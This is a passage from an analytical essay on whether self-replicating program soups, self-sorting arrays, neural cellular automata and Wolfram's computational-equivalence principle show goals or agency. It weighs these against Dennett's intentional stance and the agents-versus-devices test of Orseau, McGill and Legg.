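The compression measure detects a replicator only after it has taken over, so it can't show how the first one arose. Knierim and colleagues, including two of the original team, developed a test for individual programs. They put a candidate in front of random bytes and run the pair. Then they take the second half of the result, put it in front of new random bytes and run that pair, and so on for five generations. They repeat this chain several times. The candidate passes if the process reliably preserves at least 48 of its 64 bytes.

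Knierim and colleagues used this test to compare the soup with methods in which programs never interact. In most of these methods, they generated random programs until one passed.

| How the programs were produced | Average number tested before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, with byte frequencies taken from soups shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
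| Random, with half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one program's length apart, as a copier requires. The researchers supplied that knowledge, and it made a large difference. When they instead changed existing programs gradually, altering each byte with a probability of 1 in 100, the last method in the table needed about a million programs and the uniform one needed 440 million. Interaction therefore does better than uniform random search but worse than random search that someone has tuned. Cotler and colleagues mention that John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, had earlier found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search.

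Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators are built up from smaller pieces that have already been copied. They cancelled any interaction that joined such pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later under the strictest limits. Even when the researchers banned copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1, a replicator appeared in about 40% of runs within 50 million epochs. In these restricted soups, the replicators could not take over. Chance is therefore enough to produce the first replicator in BFF, which then needs interaction to spread.

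### Copying and agency

Self-copying programs do arise without anyone designing them or arranging the soup to produce them, which is part of what the emergence claim needs. But the case for calling such a program an agent is weak. It copies itself whatever its partner contains because it writes over the partner without reading it, much as the 0101 machine prints over stray 1s, so it only seems to be overcoming a disturbance. If a mutation breaks its copying loop, nothing in the program detects or repairs the fault.

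A replicator's spread doesn't show that it is trying to spread. The soup fills with copies because replicators copy themselves, which would happen whether or not anything had spreading as a goal. Red dye also spreads through water, an example Cotler and colleagues use to distinguish genuine self-replication from superficial copying.

They add that replicators in program soups copy only a description. The interpreter, which turns that description into action, is part of the soup's fixed laws. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that *Computational Life* depends on a fixed interpreter. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton had to build the copying machinery as well, and so do the loops that Christopher Langton designed in 1984, which are patterns of 86 cells in an automaton with eight cell states. The loops are not computationally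 universal, so a pattern can reproduce without being universal itself. Universality is also not enough for reproduction, since Cotler and colleagues also proved that a universal automaton can lack self-replication.

### Replicators with a task

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave the programs something else to do. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 regions, and assigned each region a polynomial to calculate. The simulation tested programs on three inputs. A program that failed had a 0.3 chance of interacting with another. For a program that passed, the chance was

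p = 1 − C × k / 512,

where k is the average number of steps it used and C sets the penalty for using many. With C at 0.3, a program that took 256 steps had a 0.85 chance. Passing the test did not copy the program, which still had to copy itself during the interaction.

Programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve arithmetic tasks. The first replicators to spread needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they took over. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free for arithmetic. When the researchers removed LDIR and closely related instructions, replicators that copied one byte at a time in a loop took over, though more slowly.

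Without LDIR, programs that copied themselves more reliably still left more copies, but the best available method of copying was now a different one. An observer might say that the population had found another route to its goal, although nothing in the soup registered that LDIR was missing.

Some individual programs came closer to agency. During a test, the computer placed the input in the processor's register D. The inputs ranged from 0 to 15, so D was usually not zero, whereas during an interaction it always started at zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that checked D. If it was not zero, they stopped early, which saved steps on the test. If it was zero, they kept running. These programs detected one fact about their situation and responded usefully, which is about as much as a thermostat does. The experimenters had chosen the polynomials and the penalty, and the programs' behavior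 evolved through selection.

Whether programs solved harder tasks depended on how the experimenters arranged the population. When programs could interact only within their own region, no region solved anything beyond first-degree polynomials. When about 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy tasks could spread and become starting points for harder ones. This mixed population did much better than populations of the same size, 524,288 programs, working on a single task. Cicala and colleagues also found that programs solved more of the harder tasks when the simulation copied them than when they had to evolve the ability to copy themselves.

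### Sorting algorithms whose elements act for themselves

Researchers have also looked for goals in familiar programs that are not usually thought to have any. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) took three standard methods for sorting a list of numbers and gave each number its own copy of the rule. They call each number a cell, by analogy with cells that arrange themselves in a developing embryo. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps places with a larger neighbour on its left or a smaller one on its right. In insertion sort, a cell swaps only to the left, and only once the cells there are in order. In selection sort, each cell starts with the far left as its target position. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger, and otherwise moves its target one place to the right.

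Zhang and colleagues use "goal" in a minimal sense, to mean an end state that a system can reach at least some of the time despite various obstacles. The arrays sorted themselves, so in this sense they had the goal of being in order. The researchers then disabled some cells. One kind of "frozen" cell couldn't start a swap but let others move it. With one such cell, the bubble array still sorted itself perfectly in all 100 runs. With three, an average of 2.64 cells ended up smaller than the cell to their left.

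The other kind of frozen cell couldn't move at all. In bubble sort, cells swap only with their neighbours, so no cell can pass the frozen one and each side sorts separately. If k cells lie to the left of the frozen cell, the largest of them ends up beside it, and there is an error unless the frozen cell is larger than all k. The chance of an error is therefore k / (k + 1). Averaging over all positions in a row of 100 cells predicts about 0.95 errors on each side, or 1.90 in total. This agrees well with the results, and similar calculations for two and three frozen cells agree equally well.

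| Immovable cells | Errors reported | Errors expected if each stretch sorts itself separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 3.72 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 5.37 | 5.35 |

The bubble array thus does as well as its rule allows, but it does not find a way around the obstacle.

### Delayed gratification and clustering

The study's most striking claim is that the arrays show delayed gratification, which it defines as moving away from a goal for a time in order to make gains later. Zhang and colleagues measure progress by sortedness, the percentage of cells larger than the cell to their left, counting the first cell as correct. If sortedness falls and then rises, the score is

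D = (rise − fall) / fall.

The average score for bubble sort was 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort, the average rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues argue that the arrays are not simply wandering, because they backtrack more when there are more obstacles.

But backtracking appears even in a short list with no obstacles. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 has a sortedness of 75%. The 4 and the 1 are in the wrong order, so they swap, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and lowers sortedness to 50%. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 4, 3 and then 1, 2, 3, 4, which raises sortedness to 100%. Sortedness falls 25 points and then rises 50, so the score is 1.

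The original list had three pairs in the wrong order (2 and 1, 4 and 1, 4 and 3), and each swap removed exactly one of them. The same is true of every swap in bubble sort and insertion sort, with or without frozen cells, because the rule only exchanges neighbours that are in the wrong order. By this measure, the two arrays never move away from their goal, even though frozen cells can cause more dips in sortedness by changing which swaps happen and when. A defender could reply that sortedness is a reasonable measure too, but then delayed gratification would depend on which measure the observer chose, since the cells compare numbers and use neither measure.

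The second claim concerns arrays whose cells follow different rules. Cells with the same rule tended to gather during the sort, although no cell could detect another's rule. In arrays that mixed bubble and selection cells, the proportion of neighbouring cells with the same rule rose from 0.5 to 0.72, then fell back to 0.5 because the final order depends only on the numbers.

The effect is real but much smaller than the rise from 0.5 suggests, because the proportion also rose in the control runs, in which both labels stood for the same rule. For the bubble and selection labels, the control proportion peaked at 0.65. For selection and insertion, the peak was 0.69, compared with 0.57 in the control, and for bubble and insertion it was 0.65, compared with 0.61.

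Zhang and colleagues explain the clustering by differences in speed: fast cells reach their places first and stand together until the slow ones arrive. An array of only selection cells needed about 1,100 swaps, while the pure bubble and insertion arrays needed about 2,450 to 2,480. They tested the explanation by repeating numbers, so that cells with equal numbers could stay grouped at the end. The clusters lasted in the two mixtures that contained selection cells, but clustering peaked early in the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which are about equally fast.

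Even so, the study describes the clustering as aiming for a specific value, such as 0.69. But clustering can peak at a value without aiming for it. Smoke from a chimney reaches some greatest height, and we wouldn't say it was aiming for that height unless it returned there after something pushed it away. The same test for clustering would be to break up the clusters and see whether they re-form at the same value.

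Zhang and colleagues accept that there is "no magic" and that everything follows from the rules. They are right to advise experimenting on simple systems instead of assuming we understand them. The designer wrote the goal of sorting into the rule, and the array reaches it despite some disturbances, so it meets the working definition about as well as a thermostat does. Clustering is a side effect of differences in speed. Neither behavior depends on Turing completeness, since a row of 100 cells has finitely many arrangements and can only sort.

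### Images that regrow

Growing neural cellular automata, which Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced in 2020, are better candidates for having a goal. Each cell's state consists of 16 numbers, some of which set its colour. Every cell updates its state using the same small neural network, whose only inputs are the states of the cell and its neighbours. According to *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026), the network has about 8,000 adjustable numbers. One trained automaton grew from a single cell into an image of about 500 live cells, and when the researchers destroyed part of the image, the remaining cells rebuilt it.

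The image comes from training, in which a computer starts from a seed, runs the automaton, compares the result with a target picture and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals* (2023) describes how the original work also started some runs from fully grown images and, in one version, damaged them first. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics* (2026) used a version in which the computer trained on eight images at a time, cut circular holes in three of them, and gave the automaton between 64 and 96 steps to produce the target. The training therefore selected for repair as well as growth.

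Some neural cellular automata can repair damage without being trained to do so. *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) reports a three-dimensional tree that regrew after the researchers cut it in half, although they had not trained it on damage. Working machines, such as a flying machine, were less able to regrow without such training. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found that an automaton trained on one texture could repair it without special training, but one trained on several textures needed that training. Some repair may be possible without it because growing from a seed already involves completing an unfinished pattern.

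These automata fit the working definition well. Their cells take in information about their neighbours, and the image returns after many kinds of damage, including damage in places left intact during training. As with the thermostat, someone else chose the target, and the trained rule can't change it. The automata recover because training selected a rule that recovers, not because of universality. Computers built in Life are fragile even though Life is universal.

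### Measures of open-endedness

None of these experiments has been shown to be open-ended. *Computational Life* reports that increasingly complex dynamics continued to emerge after replicators took over, but the runs were of limited length, so the change might eventually have stopped. Cicala and colleagues say that their programs reached a ceiling, partly because each had only 32 bytes. With longer runs and more tasks, programs evolved that could calculate sixth-degree polynomials, but the experimenters had still chosen those polynomials.

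Researchers don't agree on what to measure. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) says there is no full consensus on the definition of open-ended evolution, and *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists several measures. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's "evolutionary activity" broadly tracks whether new components stay in use. A set of measures called MODES covers lineages that last, including whether they are new and how complex they have become. Other measures use compression. The Flow-Lenia paper also notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity, and *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) says most fall short of the unbounded innovation seen in biology.

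A more recent measure, from *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses an image-recognition model to compare frames of a simulation. Each frame's score is one minus its similarity to the most similar earlier frame, so a frame unlike any before it scores highly. But a slideshow of unrelated photographs would also score well, though it has no goals and acquires no new abilities.

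*TerraLingua* (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to decide in advance which kinds of novelty to count, while an open-ended system is supposed to produce kinds that nobody anticipated. A finite run also can't prove that a system would pass every level of complexity, only that it passed a particular level.

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution* describes a weaker standard, which it calls effective open-endedness. Life on Earth meets it because there are so many possible organisms that we can expect evolution to keep producing new ones over geological time. To meet even this standard, a soup would have to keep producing new adaptations for as long as anyone could reasonably run it, and no one has shown that any of these soups does.

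## Wolfram's argument that simple programs match minds

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who founded the company behind the software *Mathematica*, claims that rows of cells following very simple rules perform computations as sophisticated as those of the weather or a human brain. If he is right, and if intelligence consists of sophisticated computation, simple programs already match minds without evolution or training.

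### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram's central claim, which he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is that nearly all "processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication". He treats any process as a computation, whether or not the computation has a purpose. A cellular automaton, he notes, may compute only its own behaviour. He then proposes that no process in nature or in a brain is more sophisticated than the computations of a universal machine. Finally, he claims that almost every process reaches this limit unless its behaviour is obviously simple, as when a pattern dies out or repeats. He describes this last claim as much stronger than the claim that a limit exists.

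Wolfram's principle also goes well beyond the proofs of universality. Cook's proof shows that for every computation there is some starting row from which Rule 110 carries it out. Wolfram acknowledges that such a proof doesn't establish what the rule does from a typical simple start. Under his principle, behaviour that doesn't look simple will almost always be a computation of the highest sophistication, whatever the rule and the starting row.

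Rule 30, another eight-case rule for a line of cells, was one of Wolfram's main examples. Each cell takes its left neighbour's value, or the opposite value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is a 1. From a single 1, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001, and much of the later pattern looks random. Wolfram strongly suspects that essentially every possible computation occurs somewhere in this pattern. The principle implies the stronger claim that almost any behaviour in the pattern that isn't obviously simple is already as sophisticated as a computation can be. Neither claim follows from Cook's proof, which is about a different rule and carefully prepared starting rows.

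Wolfram calls his principle of computational equivalence a "bold hypothesis", and says it is partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition. That mixture makes it hard to test. If someone found a process that looked complicated but was not universal, a defender could count it among the exceptions allowed by the words "almost all" in the principle, or say that it was obviously simple after all. Some exceptions do exist, such as the machines built on Friedberg and Muchnik's problems, whose halting is undecidable although they are not universal.

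The statistician Cosma Shalizi complains that Wolfram never gives a measure of complexity. Such a measure would make the principle easier to test. In his review, *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, Shalizi says that Wolfram counts things as complex if they look interesting and pass standard tests for randomness. The first criterion depends partly on human eyesight. A long series of coin tosses also passes the randomness tests, but that isn't evidence that the coin is computing anything. Shalizi acknowledges that he isn't neutral, because lawyers for Wolfram's company once threatened to sue him and his co-authors over a citation, but his point about measurement doesn't depend on his opinion of Wolfram.

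The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was milder. In his *Book Review* (2002), he wrote that the principle seemed to express the conventional wisdom in theoretical computer science, where people had long known that universality turns up easily. He was more interested in how the input is encoded, which the principle leaves out. A tiny universal machine needs its input in an extremely complicated code, so a short rule doesn't make a problem easy unless someone can also find the code. For Aaronson, the real question is whether an extremely short program can solve a problem people care about, such as multiplying matrices, given input in a standard form, and Wolfram offered no example of such a program.

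Aaronson also showed that questions about a universal rule can be easy in most cases. One such question is whether Rule 110, which is universal, could have produced a given row of n cells in exactly t steps from a starting row that passes some quick test. There are 2ⁿ possible rows, and each leads to one final row, so a final row has on average one starting row. Fewer than 1 in 100 final rows can therefore have more than 100 starting rows. For nearly all final rows, a computer can work backwards to list the possible starting rows and check each one in a reasonable time, as long as t is not too large.

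### The weather and intelligence

Wolfram makes his argument about minds in the book's section *Intelligence in the Universe*. He writes that people usually assume intelligence has something to do with the ability to perform sophisticated computations. By his principle, a vast range of systems perform computations as sophisticated as ours, so to the extent that intelligence is this ability, it should be widespread. His example is the weather. When we say that the weather has a mind of its own, we attribute something like intelligence to a moving fluid, and on his view this is more reasonable than it sounds.

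Wolfram then asks whether true intelligence requires something more, and considers learning, adaptation and abstraction. He thinks each occurs in systems nobody would call intelligent. A fluid that carves a lasting channel in a solid surface has a kind of memory, because the channel affects where it flows later. A fluid flowing around a complicated object adapts to it, in the sense that it minimises the energy it dissipates. Some features of any computation can serve as abstract representations of its input. He concludes that there is probably no general definition of intelligence, and that any workable definition will depend on details specific to humans.

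This qualification means that Wolfram does not simply declare the weather intelligent. He takes a similar view of life. He expects simple systems to share almost any general feature we might use to define life, but he thinks we would not consider most of them even close to being alive, because they lack details such as proteins and cell membranes.

Elsewhere Wolfram is less careful and drops the condition "in as much as", which his conclusion depends on. In his summary of the argument, he writes that when it comes to computation "or intelligence", we are no more sophisticated than all sorts of simple programs. He even presents his principle as a computational revival of animism, the belief that a spirit like ours drives complex things in nature.

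If intelligence were just computational sophistication, the principle would make far too many things intelligent. A decomposing brain is not an obviously simple process, so by the principle its computations are almost certainly as sophisticated as a living brain's. The two must differ in how they are organised and what they do with their computations. Wolfram also reports in his notes that damage to a small part of the brain can apparently remove a person's will to act. The rest of the brain is still enormously complicated, so its level of sophistication can't explain what the person has lost.

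MathWorld's *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, an entry in the online encyclopedia run by Wolfram's company, says that brains and weather systems can in principle compute the same things as a computer, so that computation is only a question of translating inputs and outputs. But the translation could require most of the computation. To play chess with the weather, someone would have to turn each position into temperatures and winds across the atmosphere, keep everything else from interfering, and know which later winds stood for a move. A person or machine that could do all this could probably choose the move without the weather.

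The weather doesn't seem to have a goal either. If someone warms a room that has a thermostat, the heater stays off until the room is back near 20 degrees. Warming a patch of the atmosphere may change next month's weather, but nothing about the new weather counts as a failure. The warmed air will cool again, but that isn't evidence of a goal, since a cup of tea also cools. To call the weather an agent on the working definition, one would have to say what result it brings about despite disturbances, and showing that its computing power equals a mind's doesn't identify such a result.

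The inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly objected to Wolfram's examples that, however long Rule 110 runs, it keeps making the same kinds of pattern and never produces organisms or minds. His evidence is limited, since people have seen only finite runs. If Rule 110 is computationally irreducible, nobody can be sure what a much longer run would contain without carrying it out. Still, he is right that the runs so far don't support the emergence claim.

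Wolfram could answer that Rule 110 would simulate organisms if given the right starting row, but that shows only that the simulation is possible, and someone would have to prepare the row. He could also answer that the existing patterns are already as sophisticated as any organism. That would concede Kurzweil's point, because organisms would then have something that computational sophistication doesn't measure. Shalizi makes much the same criticism from the mathematical side. He agrees that what we learn about the power of one universal computer is true of the others, but says it doesn't follow that all intelligent beings have much in common.

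### Purpose as a shorter description

Wolfram does not think that his simple programs have goals. He says that his book goes further than traditional science in removing purpose from the study of nature, and that people will find complex behaviour by studying programs they built without a purpose in mind. In a note on possible purposes, he writes that we tend to speak of a purpose only when doing so is simpler than describing the behaviour directly.

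The thermostat passes this test because "it keeps the room near 20 degrees" is much shorter than a list of every time the heater went on or off. Rule 30 does worse. We could say that its purpose is to produce the middle column of its pattern, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, but unless we already know about Rule 30, we have no simpler way to describe that column. Wolfram makes the same point about the digits of π. A machine that printed them might seem purposeful to a mathematician, who has a short description of them, but someone who had never heard of π would see only a string of digits.

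On Wolfram's view, whether a system has a purpose therefore depends partly on the concepts of whoever describes it. Whether or not this is right, it is very different from the identity claim. Rule 30 and a brain could be equal in computational sophistication, and a description in terms of purposes would still be useful for only one of them.

### Irreducibility and free will

Wolfram's account of free will relies on computational irreducibility. Our brains presumably follow definite laws, yet our decisions often seem free of them. Wolfram suspects that the brain's overall behaviour is an irreducible computation, which means there is no quicker way to find out what a person will do than to go through essentially the same steps as the person's brain. Even someone who knew the rules for each nerve cell would have no formula for the decision. Wolfram thinks this gap between the rules and the behaviour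 is why the will appears free.

Wolfram says that we might well describe one cellular automaton as just deciding to do this or that, although each of its cells follows a fixed rule. He thinks that in practice we call behaviour free mainly because we can't readily predict it, whereas we treat the simple responses of lower animals as reflexes. He also argues that this unpredictability needs no outside source, such as quantum randomness, because a system with fixed rules can produce it by itself. He adds that human thinking does depend on outside input, which may set off a train of thought that runs for a while and then dies out.

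His account changed little in the following years. *Stephen Wolfram (and I) on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012) reproduces an interview in which he again used the complex, seemingly random behaviour of simple deterministic systems to explain the apparent conflict between free will and determinism. In his 2017 retrospective, *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View*, he still named the Principle of Computational Equivalence as one of the book's big ideas and began his explanation of it by treating every process as a computation.

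Wolfram did not define irreducibility formally. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that a function f is irreducible if every efficient machine that computes f(n) must essentially compute f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1) first. The thermostat in the small room is clearly not irreducible in this sense, because it repeats every eight steps from step 4 onwards. Its state at step 1,000,004 is the same as at step 4, so we can skip the steps between. Yet the thermostat arguably has a goal, while Rule 30, which may well be irreducible, has no obvious one.

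Unpredictability is an even worse guide. Suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step, and drop the whole-number part. Any error in measuring the starting number also doubles, so an error of one billionth grows to about the size of the whole range in 30 steps. The process is chaotic, and we couldn't predict the thirtieth number from such a measurement. But the process isn't irreducible, because we can skip the steps by multiplying the starting number by 2³⁰ and dropping the whole-number part. It also controls nothing. Radioactive decay is unpredictable too, but that is no reason to think an atom decides when to decay.

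Having a goal can even make behaviour easier to predict, as with a commuter who wants to catch the 8:05. Unpredictability may well be only part of what freedom requires, but then irreducibility doesn't explain the rest, which is what separates a person from a radioactive atom.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised a more basic objection, that a will can appear free without being free. Wolfram may accept this, since he usually writes of "apparent" freedom, although his summary says that humans can show meaningful free will. He also has trouble explaining how freedom could come in degrees. In a note, he suggests that we hold young children and animals less responsible because their brains perform less sophisticated computations. But a child's brain is not an obviously simple system, so by his own principle its computations should almost certainly be as sophisticated as an adult's.

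The physicist Seth Lloyd makes a related argument, with a proof where Wolfram has only a suspicion. He adapts the proof about the halting problem to show that any general method for predicting what programs will decide must sometimes take longer than the program it is predicting. Lloyd concludes that we feel free because we can't in general know our decisions before we make them. But his proof covers any program that answers yes or no, including one that checks whether a number is prime, so it doesn't establish which programs are agents. Azadi's attempt to derive agency from irreducibility had the same problem.

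### Whether a system is the source of its actions

Marius Krumm and Markus Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, tried to get from apparent freedom to something closer to actual freedom. They published a revised version as *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023). In their example, a cook called John remembers his late Canadian wife on some mornings and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The example assumes that physics is deterministic. One evening someone scans John and his apartment in perfect detail, then locks the data in a safe with a computer that simulates the night and the morning. The computer correctly predicts the omelette using only data from the evening before, so it may seem that John's thoughts that morning made no difference.

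Krumm and Müller reply that we need to know how the computer predicted the omelette. If it had to simulate John's brain step by step, then the simulation also contained his memory of his wife, or a counterpart of it. And if John is the pattern of his thoughts rather than the matter in his head, then he was the source of the decision in the safe as well as in the kitchen. If the computer got the answer by some unrelated trick, he has more reason to worry. Irreducibility is about how quickly a prediction can be made, whereas Krumm and Müller ask what it must contain, so for them it doesn't matter whether the computer finished before or after breakfast.

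They say that a process has computational sourcehood if attempts to reproduce its output can typically succeed only by going through copies of its successive states. They conjecture that a large class of Turing machines have this property. If they are right, every universal machine would have to imitate each machine in the class step by step on most inputs. Textbook universal machines, like Turing's, do work this way, but it is not obvious that every universal machine must.

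To make the conjecture exact, Krumm and Müller use a function φ that reads T's full configuration from U's:

C_T(t) = φ(C_U(τ(t))).

Here C_T(t) is T's configuration after t steps, and τ(t) is a step at which U contains a copy of it. Whether U counts as simulating T depends on which functions φ may be. If φ must return exactly what it reads, almost nothing counts as a simulation, because U's tape also holds a description of T.

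If φ can be any computable function, far too many machines count as simulations. Krumm and Müller describe a clock machine that ignores its input and writes one more 1 at every step. A suitable φ can count the 1s, run T for that many steps and report the result. The clock then qualifies as a simulation of every machine, including John, although φ does all the computation. Restricting φ to fast functions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose φ may take only a number of steps proportional to the length of the tape it reads. After t steps the clock has written t ones, so φ still has enough time to run T for t steps.

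A restriction to simple functions also rules out some real simulations. Krumm and Müller sketch a universal machine that imitates T one step at a time but keeps T's working memory encrypted, except for the square in use. If square i holds the bit w, the machine stores

w ⊕ aᵢ,

which is 1 if w and aᵢ differ and 0 if they are the same. The key bits aᵢ take exponentially long to compute. All of John's thoughts could be in such a machine, but no simple function could read them. The argument is informal and depends on three assumptions, one of which is that φ only reads what U has already simulated and does not simulate T itself.

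Simplicity is therefore the wrong requirement, and Krumm and Müller suggest that φ should preserve structure instead. If two configurations of T are nearly the same, there should be nearly identical configurations of U that represent them. The clock fails this test because changing one bit of T's configuration can mean moving to a completely different time on the clock. But Krumm and Müller have no satisfactory definition of "nearly the same". Counting the bits that differ excludes the clock, but they doubt that it is the best measure. They leave the conjecture unsettled.

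Even a proof of the conjecture might not help John. The conjecture must allow exceptions for some inputs, because a universal machine can always use a lookup table like Block's for finitely many of them. John has only one life, so a list of his breakfasts would predict all of them without containing any of his thoughts. Krumm and Müller could reply that whoever wrote the list must have got the answers somehow, probably by simulating John. That seems plausible, but it makes sourcehood depend on how the list was made as well as on what the predicting machine does.

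Sourcehood would also be too common to distinguish agents from other systems. Krumm and Müller expect a great many computations to have it, and their definition does not require a goal. A program that computes the digits of π might be the source of its output in their sense.

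## When it is right to ascribe goals to a program

A program doesn't have a goal just because it is the source of its output. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria for when a system does have one. Some are based only on the system's behaviour, and others on how its parts depend on one another. If Turing completeness made a system an agent, it should help the system meet at least one of these criteria.

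### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's physical state. In the design stance, we rely on what the system is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone set it to. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We ask what it wants and believes, work out what it ought to do, and expect it to do that.

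People who play against a chess computer usually take the intentional stance. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett granted that one could in principle predict the computer's reply by tracing the effects of the input through its circuits, but called this "a pointless and herculean labor". We fall back on the physical stance mainly when something has gone wrong, such as when the computer isn't plugged in.

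A prediction based on a fiction can still succeed, so the usefulness of the intentional stance doesn't by itself show that anything has goals. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answered this worry by arguing that a real pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if no one has thought of that description.

His example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots that shows five black bars, except that noise has changed some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It is shorter to send "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…", provided there are few exceptions. Each exception costs about ten bits, because that is how many it takes to number 900 dots, so a plain list stops saving anything at about 90 exceptions. A better code does well for longer. If noise reverses a fraction p of the dots at random, the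 best code for the exceptions needs about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong this comes to about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. With half of them wrong it comes to 900, and the bars are no longer there in any useful sense.

Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what a system does, a view he calls mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that a belief is real only if there is a matching structure in the brain, while Paul Churchland denied that there are beliefs at all. Someone who agrees with Fodor will want to look inside a chess program before saying that it has an aim. But Fodor's stricter standard still concerns the structures the program contains, and a machine can be universal without containing any that represent winning.

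### A chess player in Life

Dennett applied his standard to the Game of Life. Since people can build a universal machine in Life, they could program it to play chess against itself. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about Life, estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal machine would need about 10¹³ cells. On a screen with cells one millimetre across, the pattern would be about three kilometres wide.

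An observer who applied Life's rule to every cell could predict this pattern perfectly. But by Dennett's rough figures, predicting one chess move would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or about 10¹⁸ applications of the rule. An observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters has much less to track, but must qualify predictions with "unless some debris gets in the way". It is easier still to think in terms of the Turing machine's symbols and states, and easiest to ask what White's best move is.

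That last method is risky because the program may play badly. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out only about nine-tenths of the legal moves in chess. If White has thirty legal moves, the observer is left with three, a gain of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information per move. That is a modest gain, but it takes almost no computation compared with 10¹⁸ calculations.

The saving justifies ascribing an aim to the chess program, but not to Life's rule. The same rule governs every Life grid, including one that contains only a block, and "it is trying to achieve checkmate" would be useless for predicting nearly all of them. The saving also doesn't justify ascribing aims to every pattern. We can already predict a block by saying that it stays as it is, and "it wants to stay as it is" only makes the description longer. Even in the chess-playing grid, the program plays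 both White and Black, so the grid as a whole isn't trying to make either side win.

Universality explains how someone could build a chess player out of cells in the Game of Life, but it plays no part in predicting what that player will do. An observer who describes the player in terms of chess positions, rather than symbols and states, no longer mentions the universal machine.

### Agent or device

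Dennett leaves open how much better than the alternatives the intentional stance has to work before we adopt it. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this sort of comparison into a calculation.

They take a record of a system's inputs x and outputs y, and compare two families of explanation. In one, the system is a device, which reacts to its inputs according to some rule d. In the other, it is an agent, which usually chooses the best action for some goal u and sometimes makes mistakes. Each family gives the record a probability, averaged over its members:

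M_device = Σ w_d × P(y | x, d)

M_agent = Σ w_u × P(y | x, u)

The weights w express how plausible each rule or goal was beforehand. If the two families start out equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had four goals, one for each balloon. The device family had rules that depended only on the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

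In one run the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of this path was e^(−18.16), or about 1.3 in 100 million, under the device family and e^(−11.31), or about 1.2 in 100,000, under the agent family. The second figure is about 940 times the first, so the probability that the triangle was an agent was 940/941, or about 0.999. When the triangle went round in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the device family was much more probable. A 66-step path to the blue balloon, which was only 36 steps away, still counted as an agent's because no simple reaction would have brought the triangle there.

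The calculation also distinguishes having a goal from being unpredictable. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, neither family explained the path well, and the probability that the triangle was an agent was only 0.08.

In another run, which is relevant to open-ended agents, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. Agents with a single fixed goal explained this path much worse than devices did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), agents explained it better than devices by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. The same path can therefore look like a device's or an agent's, depending on whether the observer allows for changes of goal. The goals all came from a list of four, so an agent that adopted a goal outside the list might well have looked like a device.

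A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short explanations of its behavior. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play well without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short. Yet a fixed network that turns each position into a move is far from Turing complete.

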